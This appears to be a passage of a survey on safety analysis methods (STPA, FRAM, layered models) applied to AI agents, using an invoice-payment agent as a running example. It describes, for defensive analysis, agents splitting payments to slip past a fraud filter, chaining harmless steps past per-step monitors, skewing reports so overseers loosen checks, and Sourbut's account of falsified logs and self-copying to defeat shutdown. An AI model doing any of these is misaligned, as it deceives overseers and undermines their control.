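The findings complement each other. STECA shows that the public documents assign nobody to keep certain policies up to date, and the FRAM drift pattern describes what could happen as a result. STPA shows that a late warning can make a shutdown useless, and the FRAM model includes a similar delay, in which the monitors' score arrives after the reviewer's decision. Slater (2025), in *The Full Set*, also favours combining STPA, because it explains control, with FRAM, because it explains variation. Carlucci and colleagues recommend doing STECA first, then STPA, then FRAM, so that each can build on the last. They ran the three in parallel, so they have not tested this order.

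One team carried out the whole study, so the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The FRAM functions follow the control structure from the STPA, and each pattern refers back to the same eight hazards. This makes it hard to know whether the analysts found the pattern about the agent's own standards through FRAM or because "the agent influences its own evaluation" was already on their list. Separate teams, each using one method, would give a better idea of what each method contributes.

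Language models were also used in all three analyses. They helped read the documents for STECA, wrote and grouped the STPA scenarios, and suggested couplings and patterns for FRAM. People reviewed the results, but it is easier to reject a bad suggestion than to notice a missing one. Slater warns that such analyses remain fragmented and linear without expert guidance, which would be a particular weakness in FRAM, where analysts look for nonlinear effects. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this help may have skewed what they considered, and describe the scenarios and patterns as candidates, not a complete list.

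The lack of operational data affects FRAM most. Hollnagel designed the method mainly to study *work-as-done*, what people actually do, rather than *work-as-imagined*, what managers and manuals describe. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, also says that analysts need detailed information about the system before they start. Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions, so they modelled work-as-imagined, as they acknowledge. They also assume that variation comes from people and systems doing their best, not from an agent working against its safeguards. The four patterns are therefore well-argued predictions, and nobody has yet shown that any of them occurs at a particular company.

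A company could check whether these patterns apply to it. For the drift pattern, it could track the number and age of its permission exceptions, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer. If exceptions expire on schedule and the quality of review holds up as the volume of code grows, the pattern does not apply there. To test the pattern about explanations, the company could plant harmless errors in a set of code changes, show the agent's explanation to only half of the reviewers, and compare how many errors each half finds.

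## What is a layered system model, and what does it show about an AI system?

Carlucci and colleagues described the same AI company as a table of responsibilities, a control structure and a set of linked activities. Many engineers would draw it as a stack of layers instead. A *layered system model* sorts the parts of a system into levels. People use the word "layers" for at least four kinds of level: functions, lines of defence, levels of authority, and scopes that each take in more of the surroundings than the last.

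The difference matters. If the layers are functions, a fault in one can disable everything that relies on it. If they are lines of defence, a fault in one should do no harm, because the next is there to catch whatever gets through. At the invoice firm, the layers might be:

| What the layers are | How one layer relates to the next | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Each does a job that the next one relies on | Supplier database, language model, payment software |
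| Lines of defence | Each has another chance to stop the same harm | Fraud filter, clerk, bank's name check |
| Levels of authority | Each sets limits for the one below | Financial regulator, finance manager, clerk, agent |
| Scopes | Each takes in more of the surroundings | The agent's reading errors, the clerks' use of its proposals, fraud across the economy |

The clerk appears in three of the four rows. As a line of defence, the clerk does much the same job as the fraud filter. As a level of authority, the clerk follows the manager's rules and can overrule the agent.

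### Layers of function

Software engineers divide systems into layers so that they can change one part without rewriting the rest. The best-known example is the OSI model, an international standard that divides communication between computers into seven layers, with physical signals at the bottom and applications such as email at the top. A laptop can switch from a cable to Wi-Fi without a new email program, because only the lower layers change. Kaneko and Yoshioka's *A five-layer model for analyses of complex socio-technical systems* describes a similar structure in business software, which usually has four layers: what the user sees, the business rules, the code that saves and loads data, and the database.

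*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, sorts faults and defences into four layers by function. The bottom layer contains the sensors, motors and power supply. The second contains the operating system and the software that carries messages between components. The third perceives, plans and decides, increasingly with the help of large AI models. The top layer contains the remote servers that hold training data and send out updates. In a self-driving car, the brakes are in the bottom layer and the detailed online maps are in the top one.

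A layered model helps to show what a safeguard does not cover. A filter in the decision layer can reject an instruction that contains harmful language, but it does not check whether a harmless-sounding instruction is physically safe. If someone asks a kitchen robot to pass them a pan, the filter will let the request through even if the pan is full of hot oil.

Feng and colleagues say that a system can be divided in other ways. Engineers often draw a robot as a sequence of perception, planning and control, which shows how it carries out a task but leaves out the remote servers and the training data. The four layers that Feng and colleagues use leave out people. This may explain why they describe STPA as a method for the bottom two layers, although analysts routinely use it on operators, managers and regulators.

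They also call the bottom layer "the last line of defense against physical harm", which uses "layer" in a different sense, to mean a barrier against harm. A motor too weak to injure anyone is such a barrier, but the same layer includes the cameras, and a faulty camera could start an accident.

### Lines of defence

James Reason, whose Swiss cheese model made lines of defence famous, was a psychologist who collected everyday mistakes. He once put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot while making tea and feeding a noisy cat. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how his interest in such slips grew into a theory of organisations. In the 1980s, reports on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl described problems that went far beyond operator error. Reason compared them to germs that a body carries before it falls ill. Senior people could introduce more of these problems than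 junior staff, and an organisation could look for them before anything went wrong.

The first drawing dates from 1987, when Reason was trying to work out how to show what ought to go right. In a pub, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin, and Reason added the holes. The first four planes stood for senior decision-makers, line managers, preconditions such as trained staff and suitable equipment, and the productive work, and only the last stood for defences in the ordinary sense.

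Rob Lee suggested the Swiss cheese image for Reason's existing model in the early 1990s, and in 2000 Reason used it in a simplified version for doctors, in which the slices were barriers. This familiar version leaves out much of the original model, which combined lines of defence with levels of authority. That may help to explain why adding another barrier seems the natural remedy.

Some arguments that an AI model is safe to use also rely on lines of defence. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined one such argument, in which Google DeepMind relies on human reviewers and monitoring software to catch a misbehaving model. They objected that the company had not shown these safeguards to be independent. For instance, the reviewers and the software might both lack the information needed to tell sabotage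 from ordinary work.

### Levels of authority

Jens Rasmussen's 1997 account of accidents arranges the people and organisations responsible for safety in a hierarchy. Government is at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff and the hazardous work. Laws, policies and plans pass down through the levels, and reports about what is happening pass up. STAMP has a similar hierarchy.

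An *AcciMap* is a diagram that Rasmussen developed from this hierarchy, mainly to explain past accidents. Investigators write each decision, event or condition at the level where it occurred, then draw arrows from causes to effects.

An AcciMap of the 2018 Uber crash would put the car's failure to recognise the woman it hit near the bottom, together with the safety driver's inattention. The US National Transportation Safety Board also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of test drivers, which belong at the company level, and Arizona's weak oversight of automated-vehicle testing, which belongs near the top. Only the driver was criminally charged, but the AcciMap's arrows would also connect the crash to Uber's managers and the state.

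### Widening scopes of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, use layers to plan tests. Their starting point is Leveson's argument that context determines whether a technical part is safe, so each of their three layers adds more context:

- *Capability* covers what the AI system and its technical parts do, such as how often a chatbot states something false.
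- *Human interaction* covers what happens when people use it, such as whether they believe the false statement.
- *Systemic impact* covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as a loss of trust in the news.

The invoice agent's error rate of 1 in 100 is a result at the capability layer. At the human interaction layer, the firm could test whether clerks check the agent's proposals less carefully after six months without a serious mistake. The systemic layer covers effects that no single firm would notice. If thousands of firms used the same agent, a fraudster who found an invoice layout that deceived the agent could use it on all of them.

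Weidinger and colleagues describe the boundaries between layers as gradual. Testers who try to make a chatbot produce something dangerous measure its capability and also learn how much effort a malicious user would need. People can in turn influence what the model does, as when its training data reflects the opinions of those who label it. The layers don't have to be studied in a fixed order, since economists can study the effects of a comparable technology before a new model exists.

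Some problems may be impossible to find at the capability layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of agents relying on outdated information, a problem that may become apparent only in real use. An invoice agent could pass every test before installation and then use a supplier's old bank details because nobody had given it the new ones.

### Eleven components around one language model

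The safety case that Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed concerns *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind published it in 2025 and concluded that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm inside the company, even if the model's goals were wrong. The company argued that a scheming model could do severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and *situational awareness*, a working knowledge of what it is and how its surroundings operate. Its tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of either.

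The reviewers could not tell exactly which system this argument covered. The main claim is about "AI model X in deployment Y". X might be the language model alone, or it might include the agent's tools, memory and safeguards. Y might be Google DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without a clear answer, the reviewers could not judge how far the test results applied to the system in use. The published case did not include a system model, so they built their own:

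| Layer | Components |
|---|---|
| Human governance | The person who assigns the task; the person who reviews the work and can intervene |
| Orchestration | The program that runs the agent step by step; the assembly of its prompts and other context; its memory |
| Inference | The language model |
| Control and execution | Access rules; the gateway to tools; safety monitors; logs; escalation and incident response |

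Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the company's tests covered only one of these eleven components, the language model. This weakens the argument because the other ten can supply what the model lacks. A model on its own may lack information about who checks its work. When it runs as an agent, it may get that information from its instructions, a retrieved document or its memory of an earlier session. A one-session test would not show how much it could gather over several weeks. The reviewers therefore recommend that the company either test the complete agent or limit the claim to what it has tested.

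They accept that focusing on the language model makes sense for an argument about what the model cannot do. They also praise the company for publishing an unusually explicit case, but are unsure whether the case played any part in the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

"One of eleven" slightly oversimplifies what the tests covered. Elsewhere in the review, the reviewers write that the tests *mainly* cover the model, which seems more accurate. Some tests required the model to change configuration files or read logs, so it must have had some tools. In another, models influenced people's decisions without detection 35 to 56% of the time, so people took part too. The number also depends on how finely the reviewers divided the system. In one place they sort the same eleven components into five groups instead of four, separating the tool gateway from the safety controls. The count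 also doesn't measure how much of the danger the tests covered.

The reviewers' model combines the person who examines the agent's work with the person who has the power to stop it, but it could separate them, as the reviewers themselves advise. The shutdown that Carlucci and colleagues studied came late partly because the people who saw the problem did not yet have permission to act.

The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. The system model was only part of this, and the reviewers do not say how long it took. They had noticed many of the problems on first reading, especially those reviewers with more experience of AI and safety assurance. The later work seems to have made their doubts more precise, which is useful if a company has to answer them, but the benefit of the model itself is hard to estimate.

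### Two frameworks that mix the meanings

*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) proposes six layers for turning values such as fairness into requirements that engineers can check. In the first, developers translate each value into measurable limits. In the second, they study how the AI and the people around it affect each other. In the next three, they build safeguards into the design, provide an interface that helps users judge when to rely on the AI, and audit its behaviour continuously. In the last, governance bodies make the most important decisions.

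One of Basir's examples is a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients are most urgent. Part of fairness is that the AI should miss serious illness about equally often in different groups. For any two groups, this becomes:

|FNR₁ − FNR₂| ≤ ε

FNR is the false-negative rate, here the share of a group's seriously ill patients that the AI misses, and ε is the largest difference between groups that the hospital will accept. Suppose ε is 3 percentage points, and the AI misses 4% of seriously ill patients under 65 and 9% of older ones. The difference is 5 points, so an audit should raise an alarm, and the hospital might go back to an earlier version. An AI that missed 9% of both groups would stay within ε, so the hospital would also need a limit on the error rate itself. It would still have to decide who sets these limits, which is both a political and a technical question.

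Most of Basir's layers are stages of work, although the last is also a level of authority. Basir describes the layers as a control loop in which audits provide feedback and governance bodies supervise. This resembles STAMP, but Basir starts from values the system should respect, whereas an STPA team starts from losses to prevent.

Kaneko and Yoshioka add layers directly to STAMP by dividing the control structure into society, stakeholders, services, systems and software. Society includes laws, customs and the weather. Stakeholders are mainly businesses, services are what people and organisations do, systems are mostly hardware, and software includes AI. Each layer contains the ones below it, so they are divided partly by function, partly by authority and partly by scope.

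Their main AI example is a self-driving car whose human driver can take over. The AI is in the software layer, the brakes are in the system layer and the driver is in the service layer. They examine the AI's command to slow down and find several ways it could be unsafe. The AI might brake harder than necessary, causing a rear-end collision, or stop braking too soon. In one scenario, the driver senses danger and brakes suddenly, but the AI overrides the driver.

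An ordinary STAMP hierarchy can extend to regulators and government, so Kaneko and Yoshioka undersell STAMP when they say it does not treat society as a detailed object of analysis. They also do not compare their results with an STPA of the same car without the five layers. The layers may still be a useful reminder to people who would otherwise draw only the machine, but an analyst can ignore them, and their own railway crossing example uses only the system layer.

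### What a division into layers is good for

A layered model helps people agree on where one part of a system ends and another begins. The invoice firm could decide that the agent may request a change to the supplier list, but only the payment software can make it. Engineers would then know which connection to test, and the firm could replace the agent without rewriting that rule. In the Google DeepMind case, the reviewers would have had to guess less if they had had a diagram of the system's boundary.

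Layers also help assign responsibility. Weidinger and colleagues give AI developers the main responsibility for testing capability, because developers know the most about the model and can change it. The companies that build products with the model are best placed to study how people use it. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study effects on society, partly because these can take years to appear. A company that develops both the model and the product has both jobs.

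A simple picture can also give people from different professions something to discuss. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* quotes the safety expert Ronald Westrum, who told a US advisory committee in 2000 that Reason's model had become "the common language" for understanding complex accidents. Westrum recalled a conference at which six speakers in a row showed diagrams of the model. This is good evidence that the model was popular, but it may also mean that all six speakers were looking at their accidents in the same way.

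A list of layers can show what everyone has left out, and this is the benefit with the clearest evidence. When Weidinger and colleagues sorted the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 by layer, they found that most measured capability and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) similarly describes current evaluations as static tests of a model's isolated outputs.

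This check works only for layers on the list. The model of the Google DeepMind system has no executives or regulators above the reviewer, so a team could fill in all eleven components without asking who decides how many reviewers there are. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues raised the company's governance and safety culture, but in a separate argument.

### Finding the hazards is a separate job

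A layered model describes a system but gives analysts no procedure for finding hazards. Wong and Pawlicki make a related distinction between an accident model and the analysis technique built on it. In the Swiss cheese model, every defence has holes, but the model provides no procedure for finding the holes in a particular fraud filter. Kaneko and Yoshioka criticise an earlier stack of social and technical layers for lacking such a procedure, and use STAMP to provide one. They used the layers only to place the driver and the AI, and found the conflict between the two by asking how a control action could go wrong.

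The examples behind one of the strongest objections in the Google DeepMind review could also have been found without a layered model. The objection is that severe harm does not always require great stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found these examples by looking for events that contradicted the safety case. They also recommend combining a drawing of the components with a control-loop view, because the drawing alone does not show how people would notice a problem and step in.

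A layered model can still improve a search for hazards by giving analysts a more complete list of places to look. If the HAZOP team at the invoice firm first drew the firm's layers of function, the supplier database would be one of them. The team would then be less likely to examine only the steps of a payment, though it would still have to apply the guide words to the database.

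## Which interactions can a division into layers miss?

Dividing a system into layers shows analysts where to look, but harm can also start in the connections between those places. The eleven-component model of Google DeepMind's system has two components in its top layer, three in the next, then one, then five at the bottom. Each component could in principle affect the other ten, which makes 110 possible one-way links. Of these, 28 are within a layer, 28 join neighbouring layers, and 54 join layers that are not neighbours. Analysts who examine only each layer and each boundary between neighbouring layers will therefore cover about half of the possible links.

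Many of the 110 links will not exist in a real system, so these figures are not a count of dangers. They also depend on where someone drew the boundaries. With the alternative five groups in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 20 links are internal, 34 join neighbours and 56 skip at least one group, although the system is the same. Still, some links that skip layers clearly matter. For example, the person who reviews the agent's work is at the top and depends on logs and monitors at the bottom.

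### One fault underneath several checks

The invoice firm's three checks use the same supplier list. Suppose that for 2% of misread payees, the list also has a wrong entry that causes all three checks to miss the error. Each check still misses 10% of errors overall, so testing any one check on its own would give the same result as before.

Let c be the share of errors that defeat all three checks at once, here 0.02. In the remaining cases the checks are independent, and each misses a share q:

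q = (0.1 − c) / (1 − c) = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.082

The share of errors that gets past all three is then:

c + (1 − c)q³ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

The agent misreads 2,000 payees a year, and the firm makes about 41 wrong payments as a result, 40 of them because of the list. If the checks were fully independent, only 0.001 of the errors would get past all of them, and the firm would make 2 wrong payments. A fourth check that used the same list would reduce the 41 wrong payments only to 40. A phone call to the supplier that missed 10% of errors, independently of the other checks, would reduce them to about 4.

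The 2% is invented, but there is now some evidence on how often real checks fail together. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the dangerous actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did (29 of the 560). The fixed rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

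Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers. If the checks have similar miss rates, this number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of a single check's miss rate. The two judges count as about 1.3 layers. By the same formula, the three checks at the invoice firm count as ln 0.0205 / ln 0.1, or about 1.7 layers.

A firm that adds fixed rules still has reason to worry. Only 7 actions got past both the rules and that judge, which is too few to establish independence, and nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks. On a separate set of actions, mostly involving cloud systems that the rules did not cover, the rules missed 53%. A check has to be both different from the others and reasonably good. Even improving a check does not guarantee that the checks together will catch more. An extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's own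 misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

The reason the judges fail together is also unclear. Some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise as dangerous. Yang estimates that this accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess, depending on how difficulty is measured. Using a judge from another company gave no clear advantage.

People who work independently can also make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper also cites a study of twelve AI models and 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among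 five models' programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Developers also combine several methods to make a model itself safe, and these could share weaknesses too. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent and one in ten if they always fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven such methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. They found that the three methods easiest to adopt share almost all their weaknesses. These are training on people's ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three could fail if a model learned to pretend to share its developers' goals, or if judging an answer proved about as hard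 as producing one.

A more promising pair is debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. In Dung and Mai's table, the two share only one definite weakness: a model may carry the wrong lesson from its training into new situations. The table records the researchers' own judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. The table is a good guide to which combinations to test, but it cannot be used to calculate c.

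### Abilities that no single part has

Suppose the invoice agent is instructed to get suppliers paid on time, and its memory records which of its proposals the fraud filter has stopped. After a few months, the record shows that the filter often stops large payments and rarely stops small ones, so the model starts splitting large invoices into several small payments. The filter now misses payments it would have caught before.

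No part of the agent could have done this alone. The model needed the memory for a record of what the filter stops, and the instruction for a reason to split anything. Tests of pairs of components might miss the problem because it takes all three together, and eleven components can form 165 groups of three. In the reviewers' layered model, the memory, the language model and the filter would be in three different layers.

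The review of the Google DeepMind safety case describes a more serious version. An agent could chain together harmless-looking steps, such as reading a file, calling another program or changing a setting, until it had access that nobody meant to give it. A monitor that examined each step separately would have no reason to raise an alarm. The agent's ability to avoid notice would come largely from the software that lets it string many steps together. The reviewers brainstormed this scenario and did not observe it, but the invoice example suggests that a mild form needs neither great skill nor bad intentions.

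They suggest marking functions on the drawing as well as components: where the system stores information about its surroundings, where its goals come from and who can change them, and where it makes plans. At the invoice firm, "knowledge of what the filter stops" would then appear next to the agent's memory, and somebody would probably ask whether the agent needs it.

### Influence that runs upwards

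In *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), Oliver Sourbut argues that AI can act on the levels of authority that are supposed to control it. The essay takes its title from Leveson's 2012 book and applies the book's ideas to loss of control over AI, which Sourbut worked on at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Sourbut looks for ways AI could interfere with each part of a controller's job. False logs would prevent a company from observing its own AI. Lobbying could change what a regulator decides. If an AI copied itself to other computers, a shutdown order that once worked might no longer be enough. Less directly, when a company automates its research, fewer people take part in it, so fewer could notice a problem, argue about it or report it to someone outside.

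Weaker oversight makes a further breach more likely, and that breach can weaken oversight again. Sourbut therefore thinks loss of control usually unfolds over time, even if one final event makes it irreversible.

Influence of this kind is older than AI. Companies lobby their regulators, and employees are careful about what they tell their managers. Sourbut treats AI differently because its abilities are so general that it could act on any level of the hierarchy. The essay does not estimate how strong these effects are or how often they occur.

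This can happen without any intent on the AI's part. The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case describe teams that first use AI for small jobs, see that it does them well, and gradually give it more freedom and less supervision. Eventually nobody understands the code well enough to tell when something has gone wrong. The reviewers rate this as highly plausible where oversight is weak, and they rate the plausibility of deliberate sabotage by a misaligned model as low to moderate. The process resembles the drift that Carlucci and colleagues derived with FRAM, except that here it is people's understanding that declines.

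At the invoice firm, the agent might draft the manager's monthly report on the fraud filter and count a stop as a false alarm whenever the clerk later approved the payment, even if the clerk was wrong. The manager reads that most stops are false alarms and raises the threshold. The agent has no permission to change the filter, but its report has led the manager to loosen a check on the agent's own work.

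### Agents that get in each other's way

A layered diagram may show one box for "the agent" when a company runs dozens of agents that share files, budgets and deadlines. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers had chosen goals that no program could meet together. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, even a perfect program would have to treat 27 people at $4,000 each and discharge 73 at $500 each, an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to prioritize.

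The teams gave up much more safety than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

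A diagram of who sends messages to whom would not have revealed the problem, because the coders in the basic set-up could not write to each other. The manager gave each coder one piece of the program, and the pieces were combined in a shared folder. Transcripts show that the teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviours, the difference shrank by 84%, to 4 points.

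That calculation can't prove what caused the gap, and it relies on a language model to label the transcripts. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the whole program's safety requirements and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change any file. Asking agents to review each other's pieces did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider safety. The first check in STECA, whether someone is responsible for preventing each hazard, would have pointed towards the most reliable remedy.

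In that study, all the agents had the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, researchers' agents had to share an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the team achieved 30% of the best possible value and the coordinator 64%. As the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5.

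Agents running on GPT and Qwen models had the opposite fault. They stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a company that watched only the overall score would have missed the problem.

Results from another setting suggest that more communication between agents does not always help. Agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar by moving routine appointments. With Opus 5, teams that could not exchange messages succeeded in 81% of cases, against 70% for teams that could, possibly because agents in both kinds of team could read and write shared patient notes. Teams often failed to use information they had. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases that the Opus 5 team missed.

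Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The gap between a team and a coordinator therefore depends partly on the team's instructions. The coordinator also saw everyone's requests, an advantage it would not always have in practice, because people with competing interests may not want to share an agent.

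### Delays that the drawing leaves out

An arrow on a diagram shows that information can get from one place to another, but usually not how long it takes. Paliskara and colleagues had groups of users place a shared food order or make a shared booking through their own agents. One user in each group made a specific request, such as for only a side dish. In completed orders and bookings, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised them 94 to 99% of the time, but that agent had seen it before doing so only 47 to 67% of the time.

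The researchers then reran cases that had failed. With Opus 5 and no other change, the agents honoured the request 46% of the time. Letting only one lead agent check out barely changed this, at 47%, but the figure rose to 73% when the software blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages. A lead agent had helped a good deal with the shared computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities. Here the problem was timing, so the remedy had to change when the agent could check out.

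Delays at higher levels can be much longer. Sourbut quotes Leveson's warning that standards "can take years to develop or change" and may therefore lag behind the technology. The invoice firm could have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose suppliers' complaints about wrong payments take six weeks to reach the manager, while the agent's model provider updates the model every four weeks. Every complaint then concerns a version that is no longer in use. The manager may tighten the filter to deal with a fault that has already gone, which leaves good suppliers unpaid, and then loosen it just as a new fault appears. A diagram of this loop would not show how long the feedback takes.

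### Does STPA's own hierarchy share the weakness?

STPA also arranges a system in levels, so it could have the same gaps. It handles delays fairly well, as the late shutdown order in the coding agent study shows. It can also find common causes, as when the invoice firm's analysts worked from the clerk to the supplier list.

Upward influence is harder to find. The upward arrows in an STPA diagram stand for feedback, and the search for unsafe control actions covers only the downward arrows. Analysts could still catch the agent's misleading monthly report in the fourth step, as a reason for the manager's mistaken belief about the filter. They would be more likely to miss an influence that involves no message, such as a company losing the staff who understood its code. One remedy is to enter the AI in the table as if it were the controller. The team can then ask how "the agent raises the approval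 threshold" might happen even though the agent has no permission to do it. Sourbut found upward influences while working with a control hierarchy, so the approach can accommodate them if an analyst looks for them.

A hierarchy fits groups of agents less well, because it describes little of how equals interact. An STPA of the shared computing budget would probably reveal that many agents could spend it and none was responsible for it, but would be much less likely to predict that most agents in a large team would do nothing. In their prompts for loss of control, Barrett and colleagues also leave out cases in which people and AI act together as a single controller.

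STPA can be worse than a layered model at identifying abilities that arise from several parts together. Its diagram often shows the agent as one box, while the reviewers' eleven components at least include memory and instructions separately. Analysts can divide the box into its parts, but STPA does not require them to.

### Keeping the layers and checking across them

None of this is a good reason to give up layers, because analysts of large systems have to group the components somehow. An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each of the 110 possible links would need about 28 hours, which is feasible. A system with 100 components has 9,900 possible links, which would take nearly 2,500 hours at the same pace.

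When software lets each layer communicate only with its neighbours, engineers can rule out many of the links that skip a layer. They can't do so just because a diagram shows the layers as separate. Even when software enforces a boundary, some interactions may bypass it, since people talk to each other and separate programs may read the same data.

Feng and colleagues justify the four layers in their survey of robots as a way to see how faults spread, since faults rarely stay in the layer where they begin. If an attacker sends a robot false GPS signals, sensors in the bottom layer receive them, planning software two layers up chooses a dangerous route, and motors in the bottom layer carry it out. They name the interface between each layer and the next to help trace such paths, such as the software that carries messages between the operating system and the planner. This helps, but these interfaces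 all join neighbouring layers, so an analyst would still have to look for links that skip a layer.

One way to find them is to follow the data instead of the layers. For each piece of information that matters to safety, analysts write down who can change it and who relies on it. For the invoice firm, the result might begin like this:

| Information | Who can change it | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
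| Supplier list | Agent | Fraud filter, clerk, bank's name check |
| Approval threshold | Finance manager | Fraud filter |
| Monthly report on false alarms | Agent | Finance manager |
| Record of stopped payments | Fraud filter | Agent, through its memory |

In the rows for the supplier list and the monthly report, the agent can change something that its overseers use to check it. In the last row, the agent gets information about how a check works. A team could find all three problems in an afternoon, without knowing beforehand what to look for, if it asked the people who run the software instead of relying on the manual.

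The reviewers of the Google DeepMind case would draw control loops over the components. These loops could help too, especially if every arrow were labelled with a time, because the diagram would then show the mismatch between the manager's six weeks and the model's four. For tools that could do great damage, they would add a view that treats the language model as an untrusted part of the system.

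At every interface, including those between distant layers, analysts can ask what passes across, who else could change it, how old it might be when it arrives, and what would happen if it were wrong and everyone believed it. The last question is the most likely to expose a common cause.

Finally, the firm can test its checks together by feeding known errors through all three and counting how many get past every one. To be 95% confident that the rate of joint misses was below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 test errors with no joint misses. A serious common cause takes far fewer cases to detect. If 2% of errors defeat all three checks, 200 test errors will reveal at least one joint miss about 98% of the time. But the test errors have to resemble real ones, including wrong entries in the supplier list, because thousands of tests with a correct list could fail to reveal that fault.

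## Which method finds more hazards in direct comparisons?

The invoice firm can plant known errors and count how many get past its checks. Hazard analysis methods are harder to test this way because nobody has a complete list of the hazards they should find. Researchers instead count what each method produces, compare one method's list with another's, or check whether a method finds the cause of a past accident. STPA usually does better than the other methods. However, its developers ran or reported many of the comparisons, and its lead was sometimes small or absent in those run by other people.

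### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven for *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. The groups analysed the software in a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each group used fault trees on one system, FMEA on another and STPA on the third, so no method always went to the best group or the easiest system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Each group then wrote a list of safety requirements for the software.

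| Method | Average share of all reported requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA's advantages in effectiveness and the extra time it took were both statistically significant. On average, STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA in 23% more time, so by this measure the extra time was worth it. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, but considered STPA more applicable to the task than FMEA.

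Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find, but they calculate it as the share of everything the groups reported. If all three groups had missed a dangerous flaw in the brakes, no method's score would have fallen. The averages also add up to 100%, so any requirement that two groups found must have been counted twice. We therefore can't tell from this measure whether STPA found different requirements or only more of them. A group could also raise its score by splitting one requirement into two.

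Counting types of requirement avoids some of these problems, and on that measure STPA led FMEA by only 7 percentage points. But the list of types came partly from Leveson's own classification of what goes wrong in a control loop, which may favour STPA because STPA analysts look for those same things. Fault trees were at a disadvantage for a different reason, because each tree shows the causes of only one unwanted event.

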